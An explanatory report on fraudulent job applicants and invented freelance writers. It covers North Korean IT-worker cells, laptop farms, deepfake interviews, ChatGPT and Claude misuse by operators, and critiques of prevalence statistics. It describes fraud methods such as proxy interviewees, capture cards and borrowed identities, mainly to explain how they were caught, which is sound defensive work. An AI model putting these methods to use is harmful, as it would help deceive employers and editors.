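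Operators also vary widely around this average. In a later post, Okta describes a persona it calls EM, who had hundreds of interviews in little more than a year and often reached later rounds. EM's profile pictures didn't match one another or the photograph on EM's identity document. A GitHub account showed contributions going back to 2011, but according to GitHub's records, the project containing them was created in December 2024. A company hired EM anyway and welcomed EM on LinkedIn with a picture that Okta considers obviously AI-generated. Okta suspects that operators like this one are brokers who win jobs and then pass them to other workers.

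Another persona, JJ, spent most of two years telling recruiters that he had no LinkedIn profile. In September 2025 JJ started giving them a real stranger's profile and using the stranger's name. If an employer then asks the stranger's old company whether someone of that name worked there, the company will say yes. Okta recommends asking for something that isn't public, such as the name of the applicant's last manager.

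Nisos got closer to a complete count by pretending to hire the supposed Florida AI architect who applied to it in June 2025. It shipped out a specially prepared laptop, and through the laptop's camera it could see what looked like a closet full of devices. About 40 devices were on the network, 20 of them in use as part of the laptop farm. For several months Nisos worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source. The infiltration received wider press coverage in June 2026, when *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the cell's personas were working for several companies at once.

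The North Korean cell had 22 operatives, each running one to four personas. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that they submitted at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received at least 76 job offers. *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they took part in more than 21,645 interviews.

| | Okta's tracked identities | The cell that Nisos infiltrated |
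|---|---|---|
| Size | over 130 identities | 22 operatives |
| Period | up to mid-2025 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| Applications | not reported | at least 166,893 |
| Interviews | over 6,500 first interviews | more than 21,645 |
| Went on to a further interview | at most 10% | not reported |
| Job offers | not reported | at least 76 |

About 13% of the cell's applications led to an interview, and about 0.35% of the interviews led to an offer. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that share is about 0.05%, or one in 2,200. Even at that rate, each operative received more than three offers in less than a year. An operative who keeps applying will therefore very probably find a company that hires them, although any one company is very unlikely to do so.

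The interview count, which works out at almost 1,000 per operative or about five every working day, needs the most caution. The cell did keep calendars to manage overlapping interviews, but some of these were probably short screening calls, automated interviews or several rounds for the same job. If so, fewer than 13% of applications led to a conversation with a person. Team leads also pushed for volume, which gave operatives a reason to inflate the numbers on the cell's performance dashboard, and Nisos may have taken its counts from there.

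### Watching the workers after they are hired

The cell clearly used AI in its applications and interviews. Operatives used résumé generators, practised their accents with apps, and displayed ChatGPT's answers on screen while they looked at the interviewer. They still needed a good deal of human help. They gave references for one another's personas, and in some interviews an American appeared on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely.

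The operatives called these Americans "natives" and found them on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people who were short of money. They offered $300 for taking a drug test, or half the salary for acting as the employee while an operative did the work. Facilitators in the American court cases received only 1% to 14%, probably because most of them just hosted laptops or lent their names. Operatives also took jobs themselves and paid a third person, a "bidder", to do the work.

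Mauro Eldritch of BCA LTD and Heiner García of NorthScan, who investigate security threats, set traps for suspected workers with the help of the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN. *Smile, You're on Camera* (December 2025) describes how they posed as a facilitator and secretly monitored the computers that the operators used. The operators wanted to place workers in American finance and cryptocurrency companies. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (August 2026) describes how the two investigators invented a start-up in decentralised finance (financial services that run on cryptocurrency networks) and hired people they suspected of belonging to Famous Chollima, security companies' name for a group of North Korean operators.

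These two studies show what the workers do once they have access, which an ordinary employer usually has to reconstruct afterwards. They are little help in estimating how often false identities pass screening, because Eldritch and García wanted to hire the people they suspected.

### Requests to ChatGPT and Claude

AI companies can see which parts of the job the workers ask for help with. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned dozens of accounts whose behaviour resembled schemes that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), the users had ChatGPT write résumés, online profiles and covering letters, often to suit a particular job advert. They also created personas to act as referees and drafted posts to recruit people who would host laptops or lend their identities. During interviews they appear to have used ChatGPT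 to answer technical and personal questions, although OpenAI saw no use of its voice tools.

After they seemed to have been hired, the users asked for code, technical help and messages to colleagues. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or having logged in from a country where they weren't supposed to be.

By June 2025 some users were trying to automate the résumés. They combined job descriptions, lists of skills and persona profiles to produce tailored applications in bulk, and asked how to build tools to track them. In a second case study with the same title, OpenAI distinguished these core operators from a group that looked like contractors, some possibly in Africa. This second group used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write to the core operators about pay and which persona to use. More than a year later, the FBI warned that North Koreans were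 hiring people in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs.

OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, or whether they succeeded. A user who asks for a résumé and later for help with code may have got the job or may be practising. The earlier findings from Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Mandiant, on AI-written applications and faces swapped into identity documents, concern the stage before hiring, so they don't show whether such users were hired either.

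Anthropic (2025) published a rough breakdown of how accounts it linked to North Korean workers used its model, Claude. Front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the activity, scripting and general programming 26%, interview preparation 10%, and server programming 3%. Anthropic thinks about 80% of the use was consistent with people who already had jobs.

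On these figures, the workers used Claude much more to keep jobs than to get them. It may still have mattered as much for getting them, because a job can produce requests every day for months, whereas a résumé takes a few minutes, and a small share of the requests could decide whether an applicant gets an interview. Anthropic also had to guess from the content of a request whether the user was employed, and code for an employer looks much like code for a freelance client or a hiring test.

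It is hard to follow how this use has changed since 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has case studies on romance scams and covert influence campaigns but none on fraudulent employment. AI companies choose which cases to publish, so North Korean workers may still have been using ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, and having a chatbot write a false résumé is no longer novel. The report also describes people in other kinds of operation who ran models on their own computers. If the North Korean workers do this too, no AI company will have a record of it.

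### Whether AI replaced skills the workers lacked

Anthropic makes the strongest claim about what AI has changed. It says that the operators don't appear able to write code, fix bugs or even communicate professionally without Claude, but that they still pass technical interviews and satisfy their employers. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic says AI has removed that limit.

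Anthropic labels its examples as simulated, so they illustrate users' requests but don't quote them exactly. One user asks how to check whether a programming language is installed. Another asks what a smiley means, or what a colleague meant by the first picnic of the season. Someone building an Australian persona asks which country the University of Technology Sydney is in. Another user asks for a career summary in simple English that avoids AI vocabulary, which makes it harder for recruiters to spot such applications by their style.

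These people clearly lacked some knowledge that their personas were supposed to have. But Anthropic sees only what people ask for, and a worker who can do a task alone has no need to ask. The accounts may belong to the weakest workers, or to good programmers who are bad at English and new to a particular tool. Many skilled programmers also let a model write routine code. Anthropic can't tell from Claude's logs what the same workers would have managed without it, or whether their employers were satisfied. It cites "public reporting" for the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

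The evidence from outside the AI companies is mixed. The Beijing cell earned the most in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the least in the third quarter of 2025, when each worker brought in a little over $11,000. GitLab thinks the 2025 decline may be due to greater public awareness of the scheme. AI could have kept the cell's income from falling further, but it did not raise it above its early 2022 level. The cell had been operating since at least 2019, so its workers were experienced, whereas Anthropic's argument is mainly about people who could not have done the work before AI.

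The use of "bidders" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can replace a skilled worker. The cell that Nisos infiltrated used ChatGPT in interviews, yet some of its operatives still paid other people to do their jobs. Nisos's explanation is that they had more jobs than time, which may be right. But a worker who could leave the job to a model would have little reason to give a bidder part of the salary.

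## Employers' case reports, counts and surveys

Some employers have written about individual applicants whose fabricated identities fooled them, at least for a while. These accounts usually include the detail that gave the applicant away. Others have published counts and surveys, which cover far more applicants but mostly include suspected cases.

### Applicants whom employers have described

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise security threats, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team in July 2024. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, reports that the man matched the photograph on his application in four separate video interviews. He passed the background check because he was using a real American's stolen identity.

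He passed every stage of hiring, but on the evening of 15 July, security software on his new Mac reported suspicious activity. When KnowBe4's security staff contacted him, he said he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection. He then said he couldn't take a call and stopped replying. The staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes after the first alerts. He had used a second small computer to download malware, but KnowBe4 restricts what new employees can access and says it lost no data.

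The photograph in this case was a stock picture altered with AI. The man matched it in four live interviews, so it was probably a blend that included his own face, like the ones Nisos found in other personas' profiles. If so, he didn't need a deepfake on camera. KnowBe4's other lessons have little to do with AI. The names in the background check were inconsistent, and the company warned others not to rely on references given by email. Seven months later, Grimes (2025) wrote in *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee* that fake North Korean workers were still applying to the company despite the publicity.

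The Markup, an American news site that covers technology, caught most of its suspected fakes much earlier. It advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Losowsky, who had to read them all, describes them in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*. Several applicants with different names shared an email address or phone number, and two completely different résumés had the same name, address and phone number. Asked why they wanted the job, many applicants gave nearly the same four-sentence answer, which summarised the site's About page and then the advertisement. A few left the words "ChatGPT says" in their answers.

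The most suspicious résumés described past work that fit the advertised job better than it fit the past employer's business. One applicant had supposedly worked with journalists on data dashboards while employed by a trucking company. Another claimed to have built The Markup's own website. Using AI probably helped to expose these applicants, because many of them seem to have given similar models the same advertisement and received similar answers. But Losowsky could see the repetition only because he read all the answers, and a recruiter who saw just one might have thought it was good.

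One applicant with some of these warning signs got further. Losowsky happened to know someone at a company on the man's résumé, who confirmed that he had worked there and recommended him highly. The man was evasive in the video interview. He said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, but all he could say about the town was that he liked the weather, which he described as freezing, though it was 82°F (28°C) there that day. Losowsky then sent his contact a screenshot of the interviewee, and the contact replied that this was definitely not the person they had hired.

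The reference was honest, but it described the real person whose name the interviewee was using. The screenshot revealed the impersonation because it let the referee see the interviewee's face. Employers could easily show a screenshot to any referee, though it wouldn't help if the referee were an accomplice.

Losowsky doesn't estimate how many of the 400 applicants were fake. In less than a day he took the advertisement off three large job sites and looked for candidates through The Markup's own contacts, and the suspicious applications fell to a small number. (Scammers had also copied the advertisement to defraud jobseekers.) The drop in suspicious applications suggests that the share of fakes an employer sees depends a lot on where it advertises, so it is risky to generalise from a single vacancy.

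Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the AI security start-up Evoke Security, interviewed a suspected deepfake in January 2026. CybersecAsia's *Deepfake job applicant nearly fools AI‑security CEO in hiring interview* (2026) describes him as a deepfake researcher who had run corporate security for years. After he posted vacancies on LinkedIn, a stranger recommended a candidate called Kenta. IT Brew's *An AI security company’s tango with a deepfake applicant* lists what bothered Rebholz at this stage. The stranger said Kenta lived overseas, but the résumé put his last job in San Francisco. The stranger was also openly looking for work but didn't want the job himself, and he pressed Rebholz to answer Kenta's email at once. CX Today's *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk* reports that Rebholz suspected an AI coding tool had made the résumé but didn't think that odd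 for a developer.

All of this had innocent explanations, so Rebholz arranged a video call. Kenta joined with the camera off and took 30 to 45 seconds to turn it on, and by then Rebholz expected a deepfake. The face looked soft and the background was virtual. Rebholz still answered Kenta's questions about the job for a while. When he asked about Kenta's career, Kenta laughed. Rebholz now advises interviewers to ask a candidate they suspect to remove the virtual background or handle something in the frame, even though this means "an awkward conversation".

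Moveris, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined a recording and put the chance of face-swapping at 95%. Nobody has established who Kenta was. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) links the attempt to North Korean IT workers, but Dominic Forrest of the identity-verification company iProov told IT Brew that it looked too low-effort for that. The term "near-miss", which some of the coverage uses, seems too strong, since Rebholz was suspicious before he saw a face.

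In 2025, Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of the data-security company Vidoc Security Lab, noticed glitches around an interviewee's face. He asked the man to hold a hand in front of it, which he thought would break the filter. The candidate ignored him twice and Moczadło ended the call, Morse (2025) reports in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters*. Moczadło's company now pays candidates to spend at least one full day in its office before it hires them, according to Morse.

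All these employers except The Markup sell security products or services, and a story about a fake applicant is good publicity for them. They are also better prepared than most employers to spot one. Interviewers without their training would presumably miss some of the signs that Rebholz and Moczadło noticed.

### Workers found after they were hired

Companies that investigate security incidents see more of the applicants who were hired. Morse reports that CrowdStrike responded to more than 300 incidents involving the North Korean group Famous Chollima in 2024, and that over 40% of them, or more than 120, came from workers hired under false identities.

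In August 2026 another security company, Huntress, published three investigations of cases in healthcare, finance, and sales and marketing. In the first, from February 2026, it identified three employees of an Australian healthcare company as probable North Koreans posing as Chinese. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that they repeatedly connected through services that hide a user's location. Two of their passports resembled each other, and the electronic bills they had submitted as proof of address contained strange wording. The company had received these documents when it hired them, so it could have caught them then.

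The second case, at a financial services firm, came to light through the worker's equipment. Huntress found a PiKVM, one of the KVM switches used in laptop farms, attached to the work laptop. Days later somebody plugged in a video capture card, which can feed outside video into Zoom as though it came from the laptop's camera. Such cards have ordinary uses, but the two devices together would let a worker abroad appear on camera through a laptop in a facilitator's home.

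The third worker had been in a sales and marketing job for 13 days. The name, date of birth and location the worker gave belonged to a real man whose details and mugshot the police had put online after arresting him. The worker appears to have used his details with a different face. An employer who searched for the name might have found the mugshot and noticed that the faces didn't match.

These cases are weaker evidence of a move into new professions than the headlines suggest. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* describes an expansion into the medical sector, but healthcare companies also employ programmers, and the published details of the Australian case don't include the workers' job titles. Only the third case clearly involves a job outside IT. Targeting healthcare companies isn't new either. According to The Hacker News, the security company Recorded Future found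 that one group of suspected North Korean operators applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, and that healthcare and biotechnology were among its main targets.

### Amazon's count and how it screens applicants

Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had turned away more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans since April 2024, as IT Pro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* reports. A year later the total had reached nearly 3,900, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*. The average therefore rose from roughly 90 a month in the first period to about 180 in the second.

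Although the total doubled, growth seems to have slowed. Schmidt said that during 2025 Amazon had detected 27% more of these applications each quarter. At that pace, the total would have grown by roughly 3,400 attempts in 2026, but it grew by about 2,100. This comparison is rough because Amazon may not count applications and blocked attempts in the same way. North Korean teams may have stopped expanding or given up on a company known to look for them, or Amazon may now miss more of them. CJ Moses, another Amazon security executive, told DiMolfetta that applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

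Amazon begins with an AI model that searches applications for known patterns. Schmidt, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, says the model analyses connections to "nearly 200 high-risk institutions", anomalies across applications and locations that don't match. The institutions are colleges and universities that often appear on the workers' résumés. Kell (2025), in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, adds that the workers tend to put a plus sign, which most Americans leave out, before an American phone number. They also list fake employers, some of which are registered businesses with a real person who will confirm the applicant's employment, so a phone call wouldn't expose the fraud.

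People then review what the model flags, because the signals are weak on their own. Genuine graduates of those institutions also apply to Amazon, and immigrants may well write their phone numbers in the international form. Amazon's published figures don't include how many flagged applicants turned out to be genuine, so the 3,900 could include some honest people.

Amazon also verifies identity at several stages of interviewing and holds more interviews in person. After hiring, it watches for unusual computer use and changes in the quality of a worker's code. Schmidt told Kell that fraudulent workers write markedly worse code in the office than remotely. That could be because someone else did their remote work, or because the person who came to the office was a stand-in. But Schmidt gave no number of cases, and an ordinary employee who relies on outside help would show the same difference.

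Amazon has acknowledged that one got in, a contractor working in systems development. IT Pro reports that Amazon's security team noticed the contractor's keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to register, too long for someone typing in the United States. The count of one known hire against 1,800 rejections leaves out anyone Amazon hasn't caught, so the success rate may be higher than those figures suggest.

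Schmidt's account also suggests that invented people may not be the main threat, even though AI has made them much easier to create. He told Kell that the workers had moved from entirely fabricated profiles to identities bought from Americans with legitimate backgrounds. They now prefer to impersonate real software engineers over people with little presence online, and they hijack dormant LinkedIn accounts or pay the owners for access. By 2025, the workers who targeted Amazon were putting more effort into obtaining real identities than inventing them, probably because real people have genuine histories.

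### Pindrop's figures for fake applicants

Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, based its figure of about 100 fakes among 827 applicants on a vacancy for a senior back-end developer in early 2025. Pindrop's staff have described this vacancy differently in *Think You Won’t Be Targeted by Deepfake Candidates?* (Aldrich, April 2025) and *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, June 2025).

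| Account of the vacancy | Applications considered | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich | 300 profiles, out of more than 800 applications | over one-third |
| Morse, from an interview with Pindrop's chief executive | all 827 | about 12.5% |
| Shahbuddin | the whole pool, examined again | slightly over 20% |

The 12.5% and one-third figures may well describe the same hundred or so people. Computer Weekly reports that Pindrop found over 100 fabricated identities among the 300 profiles it analysed. If so, the 12.5% is too low unless all of the more than 500 applicants Pindrop didn't examine were genuine. The one-third would hold for the whole pool only if the 300 were typical of it, and Aldrich doesn't explain how Pindrop chose them. The 20% comes from a later review that used a list of warning signs, so it is the share of applicants who resembled earlier fakes.

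Pindrop used the same list for its next engineering vacancy, which drew 541 applications in five days. Staff read every résumé and flagged 101 (19%) for signs such as shell companies and new LinkedIn profiles with few connections. Shahbuddin calls these applicants potentially fraudulent. A new LinkedIn profile could also belong to a recent graduate or someone who dislikes social media.

Pindrop also advanced a large portion of the 440 applicants its staff had not flagged, to see what its résumé review had missed. It found three with internet addresses connected to North Korean activity. One of them, "Shamar", used a deepfake in a live interview. His résumé showed a believable career progression and nothing in it looked wrong. His LinkedIn profile had passed an identity check with a Jamaican government document. Pindrop's experienced recruiters approved his application even though they knew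 fakes were likely, and its detector later flagged his face.

Shamar was one of 541 applicants, or about 0.2%, far below 19%. Pindrop's headline statistics also rest on very few people. It says one applicant in 343 has links to North Korea and one in four of those has used a deepfake in an interview. The two vacancies had 1,368 applicants between them, so if they are the basis for these rates, four applicants had links to North Korea and one of them used a deepfake. Yet Pindrop describes two such deepfakes, Shamar and a candidate from the first vacancy whom it calls "Ivan X". Either way, there are too few cases to draw much of a conclusion about North Korean applicants in general.

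By July 2025 Pindrop's chief executive was quoting a figure of 16.8% fake applicants (Fortune, 2025). The company has since played down deepfakes somewhat. Its *Extending GitLab's Findings* (Shahbuddin, 2026) reports that AI-generated media accounts for only a small share of impersonation and that most confirmed cases are found in other ways. Starting from one confirmed fake, staff found 23 more suspicious applicants, going back to 2023, by looking for shared résumés, phone numbers and code. The finding about AI-generated media deserves some weight because Pindrop's best-known product in this area is a deepfake detector, though the company now sells a broader service that uses these other signals.

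Some signals are still hard to judge. Of the 1,433 résumés that Pindrop flagged, 137 had an email address containing "dev", and Losowsky noticed similar addresses at The Markup. But these were applications for engineering jobs, and plenty of honest developers put "dev" in their addresses. Pindrop doesn't give the share among applicants it considered genuine, so readers can't tell how well such addresses distinguish flagged applicants from genuine ones.

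### Endorsed's claim about half of remote IT applications

The highest prevalence figure from a large dataset comes from Endorsed, a San Francisco start-up that screens job applicants with AI. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports that 47% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States had patterns associated with North Korean schemes in the most recent quarter. The share rose from 11% in the third quarter of 2024 to 44% a year later and has grown slowly since, much as at Amazon.

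Endorsed counts applications with medium- or high-risk patterns, which it passes to people for review. It doesn't claim to have confirmed that 47% are fake, let alone North Korean. Its clients pay for fraud screening and may get more suspicious applications than other employers. The rise from 11% may also partly reflect changes since 2024 in its clients or its definition of risk.

The company's profile of flagged applicants is another reason for caution. In a sample of 175,000 flagged applications from 2026, for all types of job, over a quarter were from people who claimed to come from Texas. The most common universities were North Texas and UT Austin, and popular first names included Sai, Michael, David and Kevin. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, says the fraudsters choose ordinary details as camouflage, and that no one should suspect an applicant because of a name or background.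 His explanation may be right, but the same pattern could appear if the software were wrongly flagging some Indian programmers, since Sai is a common Indian name and many Indian programmers study and work in Texas.

Even if every flagged application were fraudulent, the share of applicants who were fraudulent could be far below half. The North Korean cell that Nisos infiltrated sent about 167,000 applications in roughly ten months, or about 7,600 for each of its 22 operatives. If an honest jobseeker sends 100 in the same time, operatives like these could produce 47% of all applications while making up only about 1% of applicants, though recruiters would still have to read everything they sent.

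The same goes for more extreme claims from individual employers. One start-up founder told Fortune that about 95% of the résumés he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans, Morse reports. A small company advertising a remote technical job could conceivably see that share if a few teams applied under many names, but the figure would be a poor guide to other employers' applicants.

### Gartner's survey and its forecast for 2028

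Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,000 job candidates in the second quarter of 2025, and 6% admitted to interview fraud, defined as posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them (Gartner, 2025). Neither requires AI, and the definition doesn't include candidates who read a chatbot's answers off the screen in their own name.

The true share could be higher, because people don't like to admit to fraud, or lower, because some respondents answer carelessly. When the true rate is only a few per cent, even a small number of careless answers can greatly inflate the estimate. The survey probably also missed organised operators, who have no obvious reason to respond to Gartner. It is better evidence about ordinary jobseekers, and it suggests that impersonation isn't confined to North Korea.

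*Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification*, a page from the recruiting software company Greenhouse, gives a closely related figure of 7% for the share who admitted interview fraud. Greenhouse is distributing a Gartner report, so the figure is not independent confirmation, and it advertises its own fraud-detection product beside the report. The page also cites Gartner's 2024 survey of recruiting leaders, in which only 7% used software to validate identity documents, although 54% thought AI had made candidate fraud a significantly larger problem.

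Gartner's surveys also show that honest use of AI is common. In late 2024, 39% of 3,290 candidates said they had used AI while applying, and 54% of those had used it to write text for their résumé. So about a fifth of all the candidates had AI-written résumé text, far too many for such text to count as a sign of a false identity.

The best-known claim is Gartner's forecast that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. Gartner announced it in July 2025 without explaining its method or defining "fake" or "profile". At a London conference that October, Gartner added that the fake profiles will "contain material identity misrepresentation". This seems to exclude mere exaggeration, but it doesn't specify whether a profile is an application, a résumé or an account on a job site. The difference matters because one operator can maintain dozens of accounts and send thousands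 of applications. Gartner also sells advice on candidate fraud, and in the announcement it directs clients to two reports on the subject.

Other companies use the forecast as if it were a measurement. Aldrich warns that hiring managers "could face 45-90 million deepfake candidate profiles this year", meaning 2025. She multiplies about 60 million hires a year, from official US figures, by an assumed three to six interviews per hire and then by Gartner's 25%. This applies a 2028 forecast to 2025, a worldwide figure to the United States, and a share of profiles to interviews. It also assumes that every fake profile leads to a deepfake. Pindrop's own vacancy had one deepfake among 541 applicants, which does not support an estimate anywhere near that size.

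### What the surveys of managers imply

Surveys of hiring managers produce high percentages partly because they ask whether something has ever happened. In Resume Genius's March 2025 survey, 17% of managers reported deepfakes, but each may have met just one, so the figure can be far above the rate per interview.

Suppose that 31% of managers have at some time interviewed a suspected deepfake, and that each manager has interviewed 50 people. If the chance of a suspected deepfake in any one interview is p, the chance of meeting none in 50 interviews is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 69% gives a p of about 0.7%, or one interview in 135. Nearly a third of managers would have interviewed a suspected deepfake, even though more than 99% of their interviews raised no such suspicion.

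On the same assumption, Resume Genius's 17% works out to about 0.4% per interview, or about 0.1% if the managers had interviewed 200 people each. Pindrop's single deepfake among 541 applicants is in the same range, although one case is too few to confirm the estimate and Pindrop did not interview everyone. The risk would also vary a lot between managers. Someone who hires remote programmers would meet far more deepfakes than someone who hires nurses for a local hospital.

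Surveys that ask about whole organisations produce even higher percentages, because a large company may hold thousands of interviews a year. In its notice for a July 2026 panel, *The Rising Risk of Candidate Fraud and How Hiring Teams are Responding* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster claims that 41% of security leaders say their organisation has already hired a fake candidate. It doesn't name the survey or define a fake candidate. If the term includes people who lied about a degree, the true share might be higher than 41%.

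The calculation estimates how often managers suspect a deepfake, and some suspicions are wrong. A poor connection can put a genuine candidate's voice out of sync with their lips, and many people use virtual backgrounds. If no candidates were deepfakes but managers mistook one in 270 for one, 17% of managers would report having met a deepfake after 50 interviews each.

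## Invented freelance writers, experts and recruiters

Magazines usually check freelance writers less thoroughly than employers check staff. When a stranger pitches an article, the editor mostly relies on the pitch and the writer's earlier articles. A language model can write the pitch, and each article published in a well-known magazine makes the next editor less suspicious.

### The Margaux Blanchard case

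From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who probably doesn't exist. Wired ran a feature about couples who married inside video games, and Business Insider ran two personal essays, one about having a first child at 45. Other articles covered Disneyland's keenest fans, streetwear, teenagers' mental health and the difficulties journalists face in Guatemala. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reported for the British trade publication Press Gazette that most of the articles named people whose details Press Gazette couldn't verify, including a Chicago wedding officiant who was supposedly well known online.

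Wired was the first to find out, and Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes the magazine's explanation. The editing had gone smoothly, but after publication Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a person. Wired concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after staff looked more closely at the story and wrote to Blanchard again. The magazine admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the article or given it a final edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

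Wired removed the article about two weeks after publishing it, with a note that it did not meet editorial standards. The note didn't mention fabrication, so it gave other editors little warning, and Blanchard was still pitching in August.

That month Jacob Furedi, editor of the long-form publication Dispatch, received a proposal from Blanchard for a report on Gravemont, a nonexistent town described as a former mining town in Colorado where people trained to investigate deaths. He thought ChatGPT had written it, though otherwise it was the "perfect Dispatch pitch". He couldn't find the town online and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests. Furedi asked to see the requests, but Blanchard ignored the question in the next email.

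Furedi alerted Press Gazette. Two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised its doubts, Business Insider took down its two essays. The other four publications later removed their articles.

Other people had already turned Blanchard down after asking for something specific. One editor described a better proposal, using a made-up interviewee as an example, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that person. A commenter on Press Gazette's website said he had asked for earlier work and received two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. He added that he might have believed her if he had first seen her articles in well-known magazines.

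The invented town and the untraceable interviewees are strong evidence of fabrication. The evidence that AI was used is weaker, because it rests largely on editors' judgement of the writing, and the two detectors that Wired tried suggested a human wrote it. The promise to interview an imaginary person looks like a model's reply to the editor's email, but a careless human could have made the same mistake. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name.

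Business Insider then investigated its other personal essays and removed 38 in total, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). Business Insider cited concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity", so some may be exaggerated stories by real people. Personal essays are easy to fake because the author is often the only source.

### Later cases of suspect freelancers

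Another writer, Victoria Goldiee, seems to be a real person with a partly false record. In September 2025 she pitched a story about paid medical memberships to The Local, an online magazine in Toronto. She said she had already interviewed several people and had written for three well-known Canadian publications. The magazine decided to commission her before its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, looked closely at her work. A doctor quoted in the pitch had never heard of her, and editors at the three publications did not believe she had written for them.

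Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in Goldiee's published articles. An emeritus professor said that, as far as she could recall, she had never spoken to Goldiee, but that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The editor of the Scottish legal journal that published the quotation told Hune-Brown that the quotes had not made him suspicious because they were what he would have expected. A language model can easily produce this kind of quotation, and an editor has little reason to check one that sounds right. Contacting the people quoted could have exposed the articles much earlier.

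Goldiee answered all of Hune-Brown's questions on the phone until he mentioned the professor, and then she hung up. Four publications, including the Guardian, removed her articles. Hune-Brown believes she comes from Nigeria or still lives there. An early article under her name, published six months before ChatGPT's release, was much less polished, and an actor's publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor. If Hune-Brown is right, AI helped a real writer with limited experience sell work to publications that paid well. One of the four that removed her articles offers $1,000 an article.

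Several editors had separately noticed problems. A former editor at the lifestyle site PS, which had removed two of Goldiee's articles for borrowing too heavily from other publications, told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor in a couple of months to ask about her. After his article came out, he heard from many more. The Local reported the following week that one was editing Goldiee's account of living in a van when she searched her name again and found his investigation.

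In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a local news outlet in the United States, published a column by an invented author. *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author* describes how the opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, became suspicious when the name on the writer's invoice didn't match the name on the column. The links in the writer's emails were dead, and the portrait was AI-generated. An editor at a company on the writer's résumé had already discovered that the writer was fake. Edwards reviewed recent submissions and found more AI-written columns from invented authors, none of which he had published. He also withdrew three columns that were due to appear.

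In this case and Wired's, payment details exposed the writer after publication. Publications could ask for these details before accepting an article, although someone using a borrowed identity could supply a matching name and bank account. Edwards now plans to find more writers through local networks. That would make invented columnists rarer, but it would also make it harder for real beginners to get a first article accepted. Hune-Brown worries about this because he used to tell students that an excellent pitch could start a career.

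### Writers whose careers began before generative AI

Press Gazette has also questioned the identities of writers who were publishing well before ChatGPT. *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities* (Waugh, 2026) describes four cryptocurrency writers with more than 1,000 articles between them in over 30 outlets. None replied to requests to prove their identities, and no publication could verify them. One editor had regularly exchanged messages with a writer called Reuben Jackson, who never joined a video call.

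The most prolific of them, Nikolai Kuznetsov, has articles going back to 2015. An image detector classified his LinkedIn portrait as entirely AI-generated, but earlier pictures seem to show a real man who lives in the Netherlands. Another writer, Joe Liebkind, used a free photograph that has also appeared on Wikipedia pages about hipsters. Whoever ran these profiles could get articles published with borrowed pictures. If the profiles are false, AI seems to have replaced only the pictures in personas that already worked.

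Many of the articles praised clients of Market Across, an Israeli public relations firm for the cryptocurrency industry. Its managing partner, Itai Elizur, denied that its employees operated any of the profiles. He said the company is suing two former employees and asked Press Gazette to consider their motives if any information had come from them.

In September 2026 Press Gazette named four more writers whose existence it could not verify. PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (2026) reports that one, Sadie Ann Williamson, claimed to have worked for the accounting firm Deloitte and coached at a rugby club in Auckland. Neither had any record of her. Two websites removed articles, as Waugh's headline indicates, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (2026).

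The evidence against Williamson goes beyond a failure to reply, because two organisations contradicted her history. Some of the others had not published for years, and a real person might well ignore a message about an old job. The eight are therefore better described as unverified than as nonexistent.

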